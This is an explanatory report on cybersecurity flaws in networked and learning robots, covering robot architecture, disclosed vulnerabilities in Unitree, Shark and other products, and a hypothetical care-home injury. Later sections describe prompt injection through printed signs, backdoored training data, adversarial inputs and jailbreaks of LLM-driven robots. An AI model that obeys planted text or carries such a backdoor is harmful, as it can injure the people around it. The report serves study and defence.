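# Cybersecurity vulnerabilities of learning and networked robots and their implications for trust and liability

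## How networked and learning robots work, and where attackers can reach them

Robot cybersecurity is the study of how people can deliberately interfere with robots and how makers and users can stop them. Early industrial robots repeated fixed movements in cells that kept people out. Many current robots join a wireless network, receive software updates from the manufacturer, and rely on learned models, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. An attacker can use the network connection to reach a robot from outside the building. Attackers can also manipulate a learned model, because it can respond badly to an image or a sentence that no programmer anticipated. Because robots move, an attack can injure people as well as steal data.

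People who work beside a robot have to judge how far to rely on it. If a hacked robot injures someone, somebody has to decide whether the manufacturer, the operator that deployed it, a supplier, or only the attacker is to blame. Both judgements depend on how the robot works and where the attacker got in.

### One command, from camera to motor

Suppose a carer tells a humanoid robot to carry some bowls to the counter. The robot's software first needs data about the room and the robot's body. The G1, a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, has a depth camera, two microphones and a sensor for tilt and acceleration. All publish their readings on the robot's local network, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025).

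Middleware is the software that carries messages between a robot's programs. ROS 2, a widely used open-source robotics framework, and the DDS standard beneath it route messages by name. The camera program, for example, publishes each image under one name, and every program that subscribes to that name receives a copy. This lets engineers add or swap parts quickly, but Giaretta and Loutfi (2024) point out in *Cybersecurity and Embodiment Integrity for Modern Robots* that it also makes it hard to vouch in advance for a robot that combines devices from several makers and whose parts may change later.

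An attacker who can reach the channels that a robot's programs use to exchange messages can do harm without altering any program. *From bits to atoms* (2026) lists eavesdropping on sensor data, injecting fake messages, changing settings and posing as a trusted component. ROS 2 offers authentication and encryption against these attacks, but Sabouri (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* that many teams leave these protections off because the certificates are laborious to set up.

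The images and the carer's words then reach a learned model. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a manufacturer's account of its humanoid control system, describes three such models working at different speeds. The slowest interprets the scene and the words and produces a goal, expressed as numbers. A faster one combines that goal with data from the cameras, fingertips and joints, and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second. The fastest keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this balancing model in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. An inspector could have read that code, but cannot read the model's ten million learned parameters in the same way.

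In some other humanoid designs, a layer that handles vision and language directs a separate body controller, while in others one model goes straight from language to joint actions (*Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). A vision-language-action model is a learned model that turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. *WB-WAM* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related model for the G1. It takes a camera image, the state of the body and an instruction, and predicts lists of 72 numbers: 29 joint positions, three values for the tilt and turning of the body, and 20 for each hand. A second controller executes the body values, while the finger values go directly to the joints. The mean success rate across five tasks on a real robot was 84 per cent. Such a robot therefore fails fairly often when nobody is attacking it, so a bad movement alone is weak evidence of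 an attack.

The layer below the learned models is ordinary control engineering. In the system described in *RAPID* (2026), a whole-body controller sets target joint angles 50 times a second, and a low-level controller computes the joint torques 1,000 times a second. The low-level controller is a proportional-derivative controller, which applies more torque as the gap between the target and measured angles grows and uses a damping term to keep the joint from overshooting. This rule takes no account of objects or people, so the controller drives a joint towards a harmful target as accurately as towards a harmless one.

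In *SoK*, a structured survey of security research on robots with large learned models, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the chain from perception to movement as a series of functions. Perception turns the state of the surroundings s into an observation, o = P(s). Planning combines the instruction u with the observation to produce a plan, p = G(u, o). A policy selects an action, a = Π(o, p). A kinematics module converts the action into motor commands suited to the robot's current state x, c = K(a, x), and execution produces the next state, x′ = E(x, c). Because each step depends on earlier ones, one false value near the start can spoil the movement even if every later component works as designed. The error can also grow. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that a wrong movement changes what the camera captures next, which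 adds another error to the following cycle.

Physical stops, force limits and emergency brakes sit outside this chain. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes that they work independently of the AI's control, so an attacker who manipulates the learned model does not automatically disable them. Cutting the power to a fixed robot arm usually ends the danger, but a walking humanoid stays upright only while its motors run. *Beyond the Collision*, an article in the trade magazine Machine Design, warns that cutting the power can cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Sabouri makes the same point about four-legged robots and gives the example of a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres a second, which carries about 225 joules, as much as a 15 kg weight after a fall of 1.5 metres. An attacker who can only trigger the stop may still be able to hurt someone by doing so at a bad moment.

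Defences must also be fast. Walking and grasping often run on cycles shorter than 10 milliseconds. In *SoK*, a survey of humanoid security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) argue that a defence that misses such deadlines helps only with the investigation afterwards.

### Where attackers can enter

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a G1 humanoid robot and traced its connections to a phone app and cloud servers. The app reaches the robot over Bluetooth and over the kind of real-time link used for video calls. The servers relay traffic and receive reports on the robot's state. On the robot itself, an update service fetches new software, and a supervising program manages that service, the motion controller and the voice system.

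To get in through any of these, an attacker normally needs a vulnerability, which is an exploitable flaw in design, code, configuration or a learned model. A disclosed vulnerability may receive a CVE, a public identifier that lets manufacturers, operators and researchers refer to the same flaw. A CVE does not mean that a patch exists or that anyone has installed it. The most serious vulnerabilities give root access, which is full control of a computer, including the power to replace its software.

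A threat model is an organised account of who might attack a system, what they could damage and how they could get in. The University of York's *cobots threat modelling*, a guide for robots that work alongside people, starts with a diagram of the system and its security aims, then identifies the actors, adversaries, assets and entry points. Moulard, Hortala and colleagues (2019), in *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model*, sort the actors partly by whether they are physically near the robot, because it could harm people close to it. In a care home, those people include residents, who may have no say in how the robot is set up.

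Moulard and colleagues name six kinds of entry point: the channels between components, administration tools, remote applications, the infrastructure that delivers code, the sensors, and the physical ports. Liu and colleagues add training data and text in the robot's surroundings. The table below combines both lists.

| Entry point | What an attacker could change | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account and remote interface | Commands, ownership settings, stored data | Internet, plus a stolen login or a flaw in the service |
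| Phone app | Commands and set-up data | The user's phone, the robot's network or the app's cloud connection |
| Update server | The robot's software | Internet access to the manufacturer's systems, or a place in its supply chain |
| Middleware and administration tools | Messages between programs, settings | The robot's network, or the internet if the operator has left that network exposed |
| Bluetooth set-up | Network settings, sometimes the whole computer | Radio range |
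| Cameras, laser scanners, microphones | Measurements | Usually line of sight or earshot |
| Signs, screens and objects in the room | What the learned model treats as relevant or as an instruction | A way to place something where the robot's camera will capture it |
| USB and debugging ports | Stored software and data | Hands on the robot |
| Training data, ready-made models, third-party code | Behaviour before delivery | The supply chain |
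| Motor controllers and stop functions | Movement, and when it halts | Usually control gained elsewhere in the robot, or hands on it |

The access an attack requires determines who can carry it out and how many robots they can reach. A flaw in a cloud service may expose every robot that uses the service to anyone on the internet, whereas an attacker using a debugging port must stand beside one machine. Some attacks fall between these cases. Surve and colleagues cite an experiment in which a laser injected voice commands through closed window glass, so an attacker who needs line of sight may be outside the building. The attacker's knowledge also matters. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker: those who can only speak to a robot or place objects near it, those who have the model's internal parameters, and those who hold network credentials.

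Researchers have studied some of these entry points more than others. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involve sensors and perception, while middleware and networks are among the areas with little coverage. As Liu and colleagues caution, the number of papers on an entry point measures academic interest. It is a poor guide to what an attacker would try first. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a Unitree robot dog from its Bluetooth set-up to its cloud service and concluded that the main risks came from the system around the model. They studied only one product, so their finding does not establish where the main risks lie across the industry.

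The effect of an attack depends on which part of the robot the attacker reaches. In Giaretta and Loutfi's examples, switching off a wheeled robot's arm stops it from fetching and carrying, but it can still drive safely. Tampering with a walking robot's gyroscope can make it fall. Slightly delaying the gyroscope's readings may be enough, without falsifying them, and such a delay is easy to mistake for a poor connection.

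### Fault, misuse and attack

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, whatever the cause, while security is protection against deliberate interference. Liu and colleagues illustrate the overlap with a robot that fails to detect an obstacle. The collision is a safety failure even if an ordinary perception error caused it, but it also has a security cause if somebody added a pattern that made the model miss the obstacle. Some security breaches, such as the theft of camera recordings, need not involve physical danger.

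An accidental fault is an unintended error or breakdown. Misuse is use outside the manufacturer's instructions by someone entitled to use the robot. An attack is deliberate interference meant to make the robot do something its operator does not want. Manufacturers already have to consider misuse as well as correct use. A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, covers self-balancing industrial robots under specified kinds of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

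An example from Moulard and colleagues can illustrate a fault, misuse and an attack. A robot follows a person at a speed proportional to the distance between them, which a third-party program estimates. If the program reports that the person is far away when they are close, the robot accelerates into them. This would be a fault if a programming mistake caused the false estimate, and misuse if a member of staff had installed a tracking program that the manufacturer's instructions ruled out. Moulard and colleagues describe an attack, in which a malicious program is designed to report the false distance. The motors receive the same commands in all three cases. In the same document, a user who accidentally misconfigures the robot and an attacker who changes the configuration without permission both have a threat score of 15 out of 15.

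### The care-home robot

In a hypothetical case, a care home leases a humanoid robot that fetches, carries and responds to spoken requests. While turning with a tray, the robot swings an arm into a resident, who falls and breaks a hip. Investigators establish that an attacker caused the movement. Surve and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid, but the setting is realistic enough, since Huang and colleagues list elder care among the current uses of humanoids. The care home falls outside the ISO draft, which applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For robots elsewhere, the draft refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

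In variant A, the attacker used a vulnerability with a published CVE to gain root access over the care home's network. The manufacturer had released a patch, but the care home, as operator, had not installed it.

In variant B, the manufacturer knew of the flaw but had not issued a patch. Mayoral-Vilches writes that slow responses from robot vendors leave flaws open for several years on average. The G1 he examined in 2025 ran a version of ROS 2 whose support had ended in May 2023. A care home in this position could disconnect the robot or stop using it, but could not repair the software.

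Variant C is a prompt injection attack in which nobody altered any code. A printed notice in the room contained an instruction, the camera captured it correctly, and the learned model followed it as if it came from the user. Liu and colleagues describe this as a failure of authority, because the system treated part of its surroundings as a command. A filter for malicious language may miss such an instruction, because the sentence can be harmless on its own.

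In variant D, a supplier sold the manufacturer a learned model whose training data contained a hidden trigger. This gave the model a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the chosen trigger is present. Here the trigger was an everyday object on the tray. The model passed the manufacturer's ordinary tests because attackers design good backdoors to leave normal performance intact, as Liu and colleagues explain.

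In every variant, somebody meant the robot to misbehave and the resident suffers the same injury. The variants differ in what everyone else knew and could have done. In variant A the care home had a repair available, while in variant B only the manufacturer could have supplied one. In variant C a software check would have found every file intact, and in variant D the danger was already inside the robot when it reached the building. A carer's grounds for relying on the robot, the tests a certifier could have run, and the case for blaming a manufacturer, operator or supplier all depend on such facts, so conclusions about one variant may not hold for another.

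## Attacks through software and communications

In variants A and B of the care-home case, the attacker gets in through ordinary software and does not need to fool a learned model. Researchers were attacking robots this way well before humanoids went on sale, and two early experiments examined how such attacks affected the robots' movement.

Bonaci and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, attacked the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery. The surgeon moves a pair of hand controls, a network carries the movements as a stream of messages, and the robot's arms copy the movements. When the researchers delayed, dropped or reordered messages, the arms moved jerkily. The researchers could also change the surgeon's commands on the way or override them. The robot had an automatic stop for commands that would move an arm too fast, and one false message was enough to trigger it.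 An attacker could make the robot unusable during an operation by repeating that message.

In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta and colleagues (2017) broke into the controller of an ABB robot arm and changed stored settings that determine how strongly the motors correct an error. The arm then strayed about two millimetres from the straight line it was programmed to draw, although its program had not changed. Someone watching could easily miss that deviation, but it could ruin a machined part. The researchers also showed that an attacker could falsify the status on the operator's handheld panel, so a worker might approach a live robot believing that its motors were off.

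Much later work stops once the researcher controls the robot's computer, without testing the physical consequences. In *CPExploiter*, Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues reviewed studies of network attacks on robotic vehicles, mainly drones. In 76.3 per cent of the studies, researchers confirmed a flaw but did not test whether an attacker could use it to cause a meaningful physical effect. In most of the cases below, researchers also demonstrated access and control, but the risk of injury has to be inferred.

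### Missing login

Some robots lack authentication, the check that a user or program is who it claims to be. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory published on 27 July by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes this flaw in a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could open its administration page without logging in, and from there watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensors and trigger the emergency stop.

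Two related flaws affected the operator's control of the robot. An attacker with an altered copy of the control app could join a session unnoticed while the real operator stayed connected. The robot and the app also exchanged messages without cryptographic proof of the sender's identity, so an attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

INCIBE names the three researchers who found the flaws but does not say how many robots they tested. It scored the flaws between 7.7 and 8.7 out of 10 for severity, marked none as exploited and knew of no fix. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), an article on a British news site, still listed the robot as unfixed on 4 December, based on the same advisory. An attacker must first get onto the robot's Wi-Fi network, which limits the attack to people nearby or those who already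 control a device on that network.

### One key for a whole product line

A cryptographic key is a secret value that a device uses to scramble messages and prove that it knows the secret. If a manufacturer builds the same key into every robot, anyone who extracts it from one robot can use it on all the others.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a weakness in the Bluetooth setup of four Unitree models, the G1 and H1 humanoids and the Go2 and B2 robot dogs. They disclosed it on 20 September 2025 under the name UniPwn, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). A new owner uses Bluetooth to give the robot the name and password of a Wi-Fi network. Unitree encrypted that exchange, but the keys were written into the software, and Makris had published them in July. The robot's login check accepted anyone who could encrypt one fixed word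 with those keys.

### Input that runs as a command

After getting past the login, Makris and Finisterre used command injection to take control of the robot. A program often builds a command for the operating system by inserting text that a user has supplied. If the program does not check the text, an attacker can enter a command in place of a name or password, and the computer will run it.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, records that a malicious entry in a Unitree robot's Wi-Fi details ran with root access when the Wi-Fi service restarted. It adds that the flaw affected both humanoids and robot dogs because Unitree derived all their software from the same codebase.

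The published demonstration only rebooted the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could instead plant a program that runs whenever the robot starts, sends data out and blocks the manufacturer's software updates. He and Finisterre called the flaw wormable, meaning that an infected robot could infect any vulnerable Unitree robot within Bluetooth range without human help. They described this spread as a possibility, and IEEE Spectrum does not report how many robots they tried the attack on. Makris was particularly concerned about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing. He said the force had ignored his attempts to warn it.

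The two researchers had contacted Unitree in May 2025, and the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026), a 24 October entry in a threat-tracking service, describes a later case of command injection in the Go2, with a severity score of 9.4 and no known exploitation. Command injection also affects other manufacturers' robots. Vulners, a vulnerability index, lists a May 2026 flaw in the software of Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work beside people. In versions before 5.25.1, an attacker could run commands on the robot's computer without logging in.

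### Open middleware

Some robots accept middleware messages from any device that can reach their network. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a vulnerability that Laflamme and Ruikai Peng found on one Go2. The robot lets owners program sequences of actions. On software version 1.1.7, anyone on the network could use DDS messages to add their own program, which ran with root access. The researchers assigned such a program to a button on the robot's handheld controller. The program stayed on the robot, and the legitimate user could trigger it without knowing.

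By version 1.1.11, Unitree had hidden the message channels involved, and the attack stopped working. But the program that ran the actions was still vulnerable. The same day they learned this, Laflamme and Peng found another way to reach it, by altering the stored actions in the phone app's database.

Unitree reproduced both attacks in November 2025 and sent out patches in version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026. It told Laflamme that it would probably leave the middleware open in the EDU edition because that edition is meant for research and teaching. Its buyers want to program the robot themselves, and the open channels help them do so. This leaves them with a known flaw that the manufacturer may never repair, a situation close to variant B of the care-home case.

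Laflamme had a better experience reporting the flaws than Makris did. Unitree answered promptly and opened a formal reporting programme that November. But someone leaked the confidential technical report outside the company, and a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it publicly, apparently by mistake, more than three months before the patches came out.

### Over-broad cloud permissions

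Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that a researcher who uses the name tokay0 found inadequate authorisation, the check on what an identified person or device may do, in Shark robot vacuums. Each vacuum holds a digital certificate that identifies it to the service that its manufacturer, SharkNinja, runs on Amazon's cloud. The company had not limited each certificate to its own vacuum, so someone who extracted one could send commands to any other Shark vacuum in the same cloud region, and the receiving vacuum ran them with root access.

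The researcher tried this only on vacuums he had bought. He used one to take control of a second, including its live camera, and the method also exposed stored maps of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He then watched one cloud region for 24 hours and counted the serial numbers of 1,517,605 machines, 673,816 of which replied to a probe of the command feature. He did not break into those machines, so the figure estimates how many an attacker might have reached.

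He had reported the flaw on 1 March 2026. SharkNinja missed its promised completion date of 10 July, and he published his method that month while the flaw was still open. SharkNinja closed it on 20 July, according to *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026). The error was in the company's cloud settings, so owners had nothing to install and even a careful owner could not have fixed it earlier.

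A similar error in DJI's cloud service exposed about 6,700 Romo vacuums in February 2026. DJI repaired it within weeks.

### Several weaknesses in one attack

Laflamme's research on the G1 EDU humanoid, published on 27 August 2026 as *UniBLEed*, combined most of these weaknesses. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) and *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) describe two separate routes to root access on the computer that controls the robot's walking.

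One attack starts on the robot's local network. The robot's chatbot accepts documents as background knowledge and barely checks their file names. An attacker could name a file so that it was saved in a folder whose contents another program trusted and ran. The attack took five middleware messages and required no login.

The other route starts over Bluetooth. Each robot had its own key, an improvement on the shared keys of 2025, but would send an encrypted copy of it to any nearby device. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the copy, but it did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. With the decrypted key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi set-up and make the robot join a network the attacker chose. A memory error in the Bluetooth program then gave the attacker root access. Laflamme made this last step reliable by using the chatbot flaw to find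 where the program was in memory.

According to Laflamme, an attacker with this access could, among other things, disable collision detection on a robot that weighs about 40 kg. He also showed that a compromised G1 could attack another G1, but he tested this on only two robots in one room. The consequences for whole fleets depend on whether an infection would spread through a building, which is unknown.

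Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before publication. The Hacker News notes that an attacker who had already obtained a robot's key could still use the Bluetooth route. VulnCheck's advisory for the Bluetooth flaw, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, covers all software up to version 1.5.2. On 1 September Unitree released version 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. If the care home had leased a G1 EDU, it would have been in variant B in August, with a known flaw and no robot software update to fix it. From September, if the update works, it would have been in variant A.

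### AI tools that find flaws

Laflamme spent about three months on the G1. *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era*, a March 2026 study, tested how much of such work an AI agent could do. Researchers from the Spanish security company Alias Robotics and their collaborators gave their agent, CAI, a product name and access to the robot, but no documentation. A human operator guided the tests and intervened for safety when the tests reached a manufacturer's cloud servers.

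| Robot | Flaws | What the researchers gained | What they did not test or confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Root access without a login; a password shared by all Hookii mowers; the ability to send commands to 267 connected robots | Harm from a moving mower |
| Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton for walking | 12 | A Bluetooth connection without a login, which exposes 177 commands, some for the motors | A suspected error that might reverse a motor setting |
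| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | 16 working commands over Bluetooth without a login, including motor control | Switching off the suction while the robot hangs on a window |

The researchers rated 30 of the 38 flaws critical or high in severity, using their own scoring. They reported a total time of about 7 hours and estimated that human experts would have needed 33.

Those figures suggest that the agent was nearly five times as fast, a smaller gain than the paper's summary implies when it describes flaws that would once have taken months to find. The times are approximate, and the researchers say they are not controlled measurements. The only outside comparison was for the exoskeleton, which a human team examined in about 5 hours with similar results. The study also did not test its claim that anyone with such tools can now hack a robot, because specialists guided the agent.

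The authors also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which makes both CAI and the Robot Immune System, a defence product, and the paper argues that such defences must develop into AI agents. A European grant for the Robot Immune System paid for part of the research. Another co-author's firm, IOActive, is also in the security testing business. It found nearly 50 robot flaws in 2017 and now writes that the barrier of specialist knowledge "no longer exists" (IOActive, 2026).

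These interests do not make the flaws less real, since the researchers demonstrated most of them with working attacks. AI tools have also improved since March. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports a test of 2 December 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude models, without hints, found 11 of 21 known errors of a kind that older automated tools tend to miss. The models also found more than a hundred new ones in one component of Linux, the operating system on which the Hookii mower and many other robots run.

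Finding vulnerabilities faster helps owners only if the manufacturer acts on the report. *Cybersecurity AI* states that the researchers tried to contact all three manufacturers, and that Hypershell said it was not accepting vulnerability reports.

### What a count of flaws can show

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1 per cent) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only 8 describe flaws that require physical access to the hardware. The other 229 presumably involve flaws that require the attacker to already have some access to the robot's software.

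The group classed 255 of the records as specific to robots. In 167 of those, an attacker needs neither a login nor any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 (49.8 per cent), compared with 90 per cent for AI software. It judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this judgement came from its own analysis, not from proven attacks.

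The records indicate that an attacker usually does not have to be near a robot, so locking the room is a weak defence. They are much less useful for estimating how often attacks happen, because a record shows only that somebody found a flaw and published it. Which robots have records also depends on which ones researchers can get hold of. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A manufacturer with few records may have secure products, or products too expensive for researchers to buy.

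The database also omits flaws that nobody has registered. *Cybersecurity AI* reports 38 flaws for which CVE numbers were deliberately not requested, arguing that the system does little to get products repaired. A single record can cover one laboratory robot or several hundred thousand vacuums. About half the robot records lack a confirmed fix, but manufacturers may repair flaws without announcing it, so the share of those flaws still open is unknown.

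The security company VicOne, which sells protection for robots, helped to build the database. Its *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* describes the community as vendor-neutral and announces VicOne's support for the group's programme at DEF CON. VicOne has a reason to want robot flaws noticed, but the database is open, so anyone can check its records.

### Malicious attacks on robots in use

The clearest documented attacks on robots in people's homes took place in 2024. In October, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that intruders had taken over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities in May. A man in Minnesota saw in his app that a stranger was using his vacuum's camera and remote control, and then heard racist abuse from its speaker. In Los Angeles, an intruder used a vacuum to chase its owners' dog. Ecovacs attributed the intrusions to credential stuffing, in which attackers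 try passwords stolen from other services.

The same year, researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke demonstrated at DEF CON that they could hijack Ecovacs robots over Bluetooth and switch on the cameras and microphones. Nothing links their method to the intrusions in May. In 2020, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues presented Akerbeltz, ransomware that locked industrial arms from Universal Robots, to demonstrate that criminals could demand payment for releasing them.

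*Cybersecurity AI* reports that the message server for Hookii's mowers still had its factory password, and that an outside computer in Slovenia had stayed connected to the server for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. The computer could have belonged to an intruder, a contractor or another researcher.

None of these incidents injured anyone. There is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw, and INCIBE and OffSeq knew of no attacks using the flaws they listed. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, because the user would see no sign of an intruder in a hidden Vision 60 session or one who only copies camera images. But the attacks publicly reported up to December 2026 involved harassment and spying, and the care-home injury remains hypothetical.

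### Defences and how they fail

The usual protection for messages is a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects any message whose code does not match. Each message also needs a counter or timestamp, because an attacker could otherwise record a genuine command and resend it. The HOBOT window cleaner lacked protection against such replays and obeyed identical commands repeatedly.

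The Unitree cases show why it matters who holds the cryptographic keys. In 2025 every robot used the same keys, and in 2026 the cloud service gave them to strangers. An attacker with root access can also use the robot's own keys to send false commands that pass every check. Message authentication codes cannot prevent the delays and losses that made the Raven II's arms jerk, because someone who controls the link can hold back a genuine message without altering it.

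ROS 2 has a security system of this kind, with a set of tools called SROS2 to manage it. Each program receives a certificate that proves its identity and a signed list of the messages it may send or receive. A compromised camera program, for example, should be unable to send commands to the motors. Programs check each other's certificates before they exchange data, and can then encrypt what they send.

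Sabouri found that many teams leave SROS2 off, but turning it on does not fully protect a robot. The literature review in *Cybersecurity AI* cites Deng and colleagues (2022), who found flaws in the design of SROS2. It also cites Sakib and colleagues (2025), who used a supply-chain attack to steal the keystore, which gave them valid certificates, and then compromised the controls of an autonomous vehicle. Soriano-Salvador and colleagues (2024) proposed an additional layer for ROS 2 that looks for intrusions and tries to stop them, which could help when stolen certificates make false messages look genuine.

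Software updates need a similar safeguard. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key that never leaves the company, and the robot installs only software whose signature it can verify. The Hypershell exoskeleton used a checksum instead of a signature. A checksum is a short number that reveals accidental damage, but an attacker can recalculate it for altered software. The HOBOT also accepted unsigned update data over Bluetooth.

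A valid signature shows where software came from, but not whether it is free of flaws. An old release may have both a valid signature and a known vulnerability, so a robot should also block downgrades to earlier versions. Laflamme and Peng used tools from a hobbyist community to install version 1.1.7 on their own Go2, because the UniPwn attack still gave them access to the robot on that version. An attacker who already has root access may be able to block updates altogether, as Makris warned, in which case the compromised robot would never receive the fix.

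Network separation is the defence operators can use without the manufacturer's help. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners of Unitree robots to connect them only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and to disable Bluetooth. He added that owners would have to hack these robots to secure them properly. Isolation prevents an infected office computer from reaching the robot and the robot from reaching other devices. It does not help when commands arrive through the manufacturer's cloud, as they did with the Shark vacuums. A robot may also connect outside the isolated network. The Hookii mower has its own mobile data connection, for which the researchers found no off switch, and an attacker using *UniBLEed* could make a G1 leave its network and join another.

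In variant A, the attacker reached the robot over the care home's network. A separate network for the robot would probably have stopped that attack even without the patch, as long as the attacker could not get within Bluetooth range. But the care home admitted visitors every day, so it could not rely on attackers staying out of range.

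## Attacks on what the robot perceives and has learned

An attacker who cannot break into a robot's software may still be able to change its behavior through its sensors or training, using one of four methods. Sensor spoofing sends a false signal into a sensor, so the measurement is wrong. An adversarial input leaves the measurement correct but causes the learned model to misinterpret it. Prompt injection, used in variant C of the care-home case, places an instruction where the robot will read or hear it. An attacker creates a backdoor, as in variant D, by tampering with the model's training.

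These differences determine which defences can help. A second sensor may expose a false distance reading, but comparing images from two cameras will not expose a malicious notice that both have captured.

### False sensor signals

A laser scanner, or lidar, measures distance by sending out a pulse of light and timing the echo. An attacker can fire a laser pulse at the scanner so that it arrives before the real echo, and the scanner then records an object closer than the real one. A pulse that arrives 6.7 nanoseconds early makes the object appear one metre closer. The mapping program adds an obstacle there, and the robot brakes or steers around it, even though every program has worked as intended.

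Surve and colleagues, who reviewed 89 studies relevant to humanoid security, describe how attacks on laser scanners progressed from simple interference to creating false shapes at depths the attacker chooses. They also cite researchers who got past voice authentication with commands that people cannot hear. An attacker needs suitable equipment and either a line of sight to the robot or a position within earshot, but does not need a login and may not need to know anything about the learned model.

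Engineers can defend against spoofing by comparing sensors, so that an obstacle in the laser data has to appear in the camera image too. They can also vary the laser's outgoing light in a pattern the attacker cannot predict, or reject objects that suddenly appear between two readings. Surve and colleagues found these defences better developed than protection for the ways people talk to robots. But researchers usually test a defence against one kind of attack at a time. Comparing sensors works only while at least one is correct, so an attacker who falsifies the laser and camera data together may defeat it.

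### Adversarial inputs

Training adjusts a model's parameters until they work for images like those in the training data. It guarantees little about unusual images, and an attacker can search for one that causes a particular mistake. Let o be the camera image, u the user's instruction and f the learned model, so that f(o, u) is the action the robot would normally take. The attacker tries to solve this problem:

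minimise c(δ) subject to f(o + δ, u) = a†

Here δ is the change the attacker makes to the image, o + δ is the changed image, and a† is the action the attacker wants. The function c(δ) measures how large or conspicuous the change is. For small changes to pixels, c can be the sum of the squared differences. For an object in a room, plausibility matters more than size, so c would be low for a mug on a table and high for a brightly coloured square of noise. "Subject to" means that only changes that produce a† count as solutions. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail has an easier problem, because any wrong action will do.

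With access to the model's parameters, the attacker can calculate how strongly each pixel pushes the output towards a†, change the pixels slightly in that direction and repeat. *BadVLA* (2025), a paper on attacks against vision-language-action models, argues that such access is realistic because developers publish models such as OpenVLA for anyone to download. An attacker without the parameters can test many inputs on the robot, or design the change on a similar public model and hope that it also works on the robot.

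A physical attack is harder because the attacker usually cannot edit the camera image and has to place an object in the room instead. That object must work from the range of distances and angles at which the camera captures it. The robot also chooses new actions continually, so it may correct a mistake in the next cycle.

The evidence on physical attacks is mixed. Surve and colleagues report that printed patches designed to fool object detectors have moved from the laboratory to real-world feasibility studies, and that some altered objects remain effective as conditions change. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Inject Once Survive Later* that patches against vision-language-action models are conspicuous and fail to carry over to real settings with several viewpoints. Both accounts could be right, because a patch can fool a detector by causing one mistake about one object, while a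 robot's movement depends on many decisions in a row. Zhou and colleagues were also reviewing earlier work to introduce their own attack, and did not test printed patches on a real robot.

### Text and speech that a robot obeys

Prompt injection works because a language-based model processes the words on a sign together with the user's request and cannot reliably distinguish instructions given by an authorized person from other text. Speech can have the same effect if the robot does not check who is speaking. The attacker only needs to be able to put up a sign or speak near the robot.

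UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) reports on CHAI, a set of such attacks that researchers from the university and Johns Hopkins designed for models that combine vision and language. The attacks targeted self-driving cars, drones making an emergency landing and drones on a search mission. The researchers used generative AI to refine the wording on the signs until it was as likely as possible to work, so an attacker does not have to guess which sentence a model will follow. Because the targets were cars and drones, CHAI is only indirect evidence about the indoor humanoid in variant C.

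Older research concerned jailbreaking, in which the person giving the instructions gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes a 2024 study called RoboPAIR, which succeeded every time against a robot dog, a wheeled robot and a driving simulator. Unlike a jailbreaker, the attacker in variant C could have left the building hours before the robot read the notice, and the instruction on it did not have to break any safety rule.

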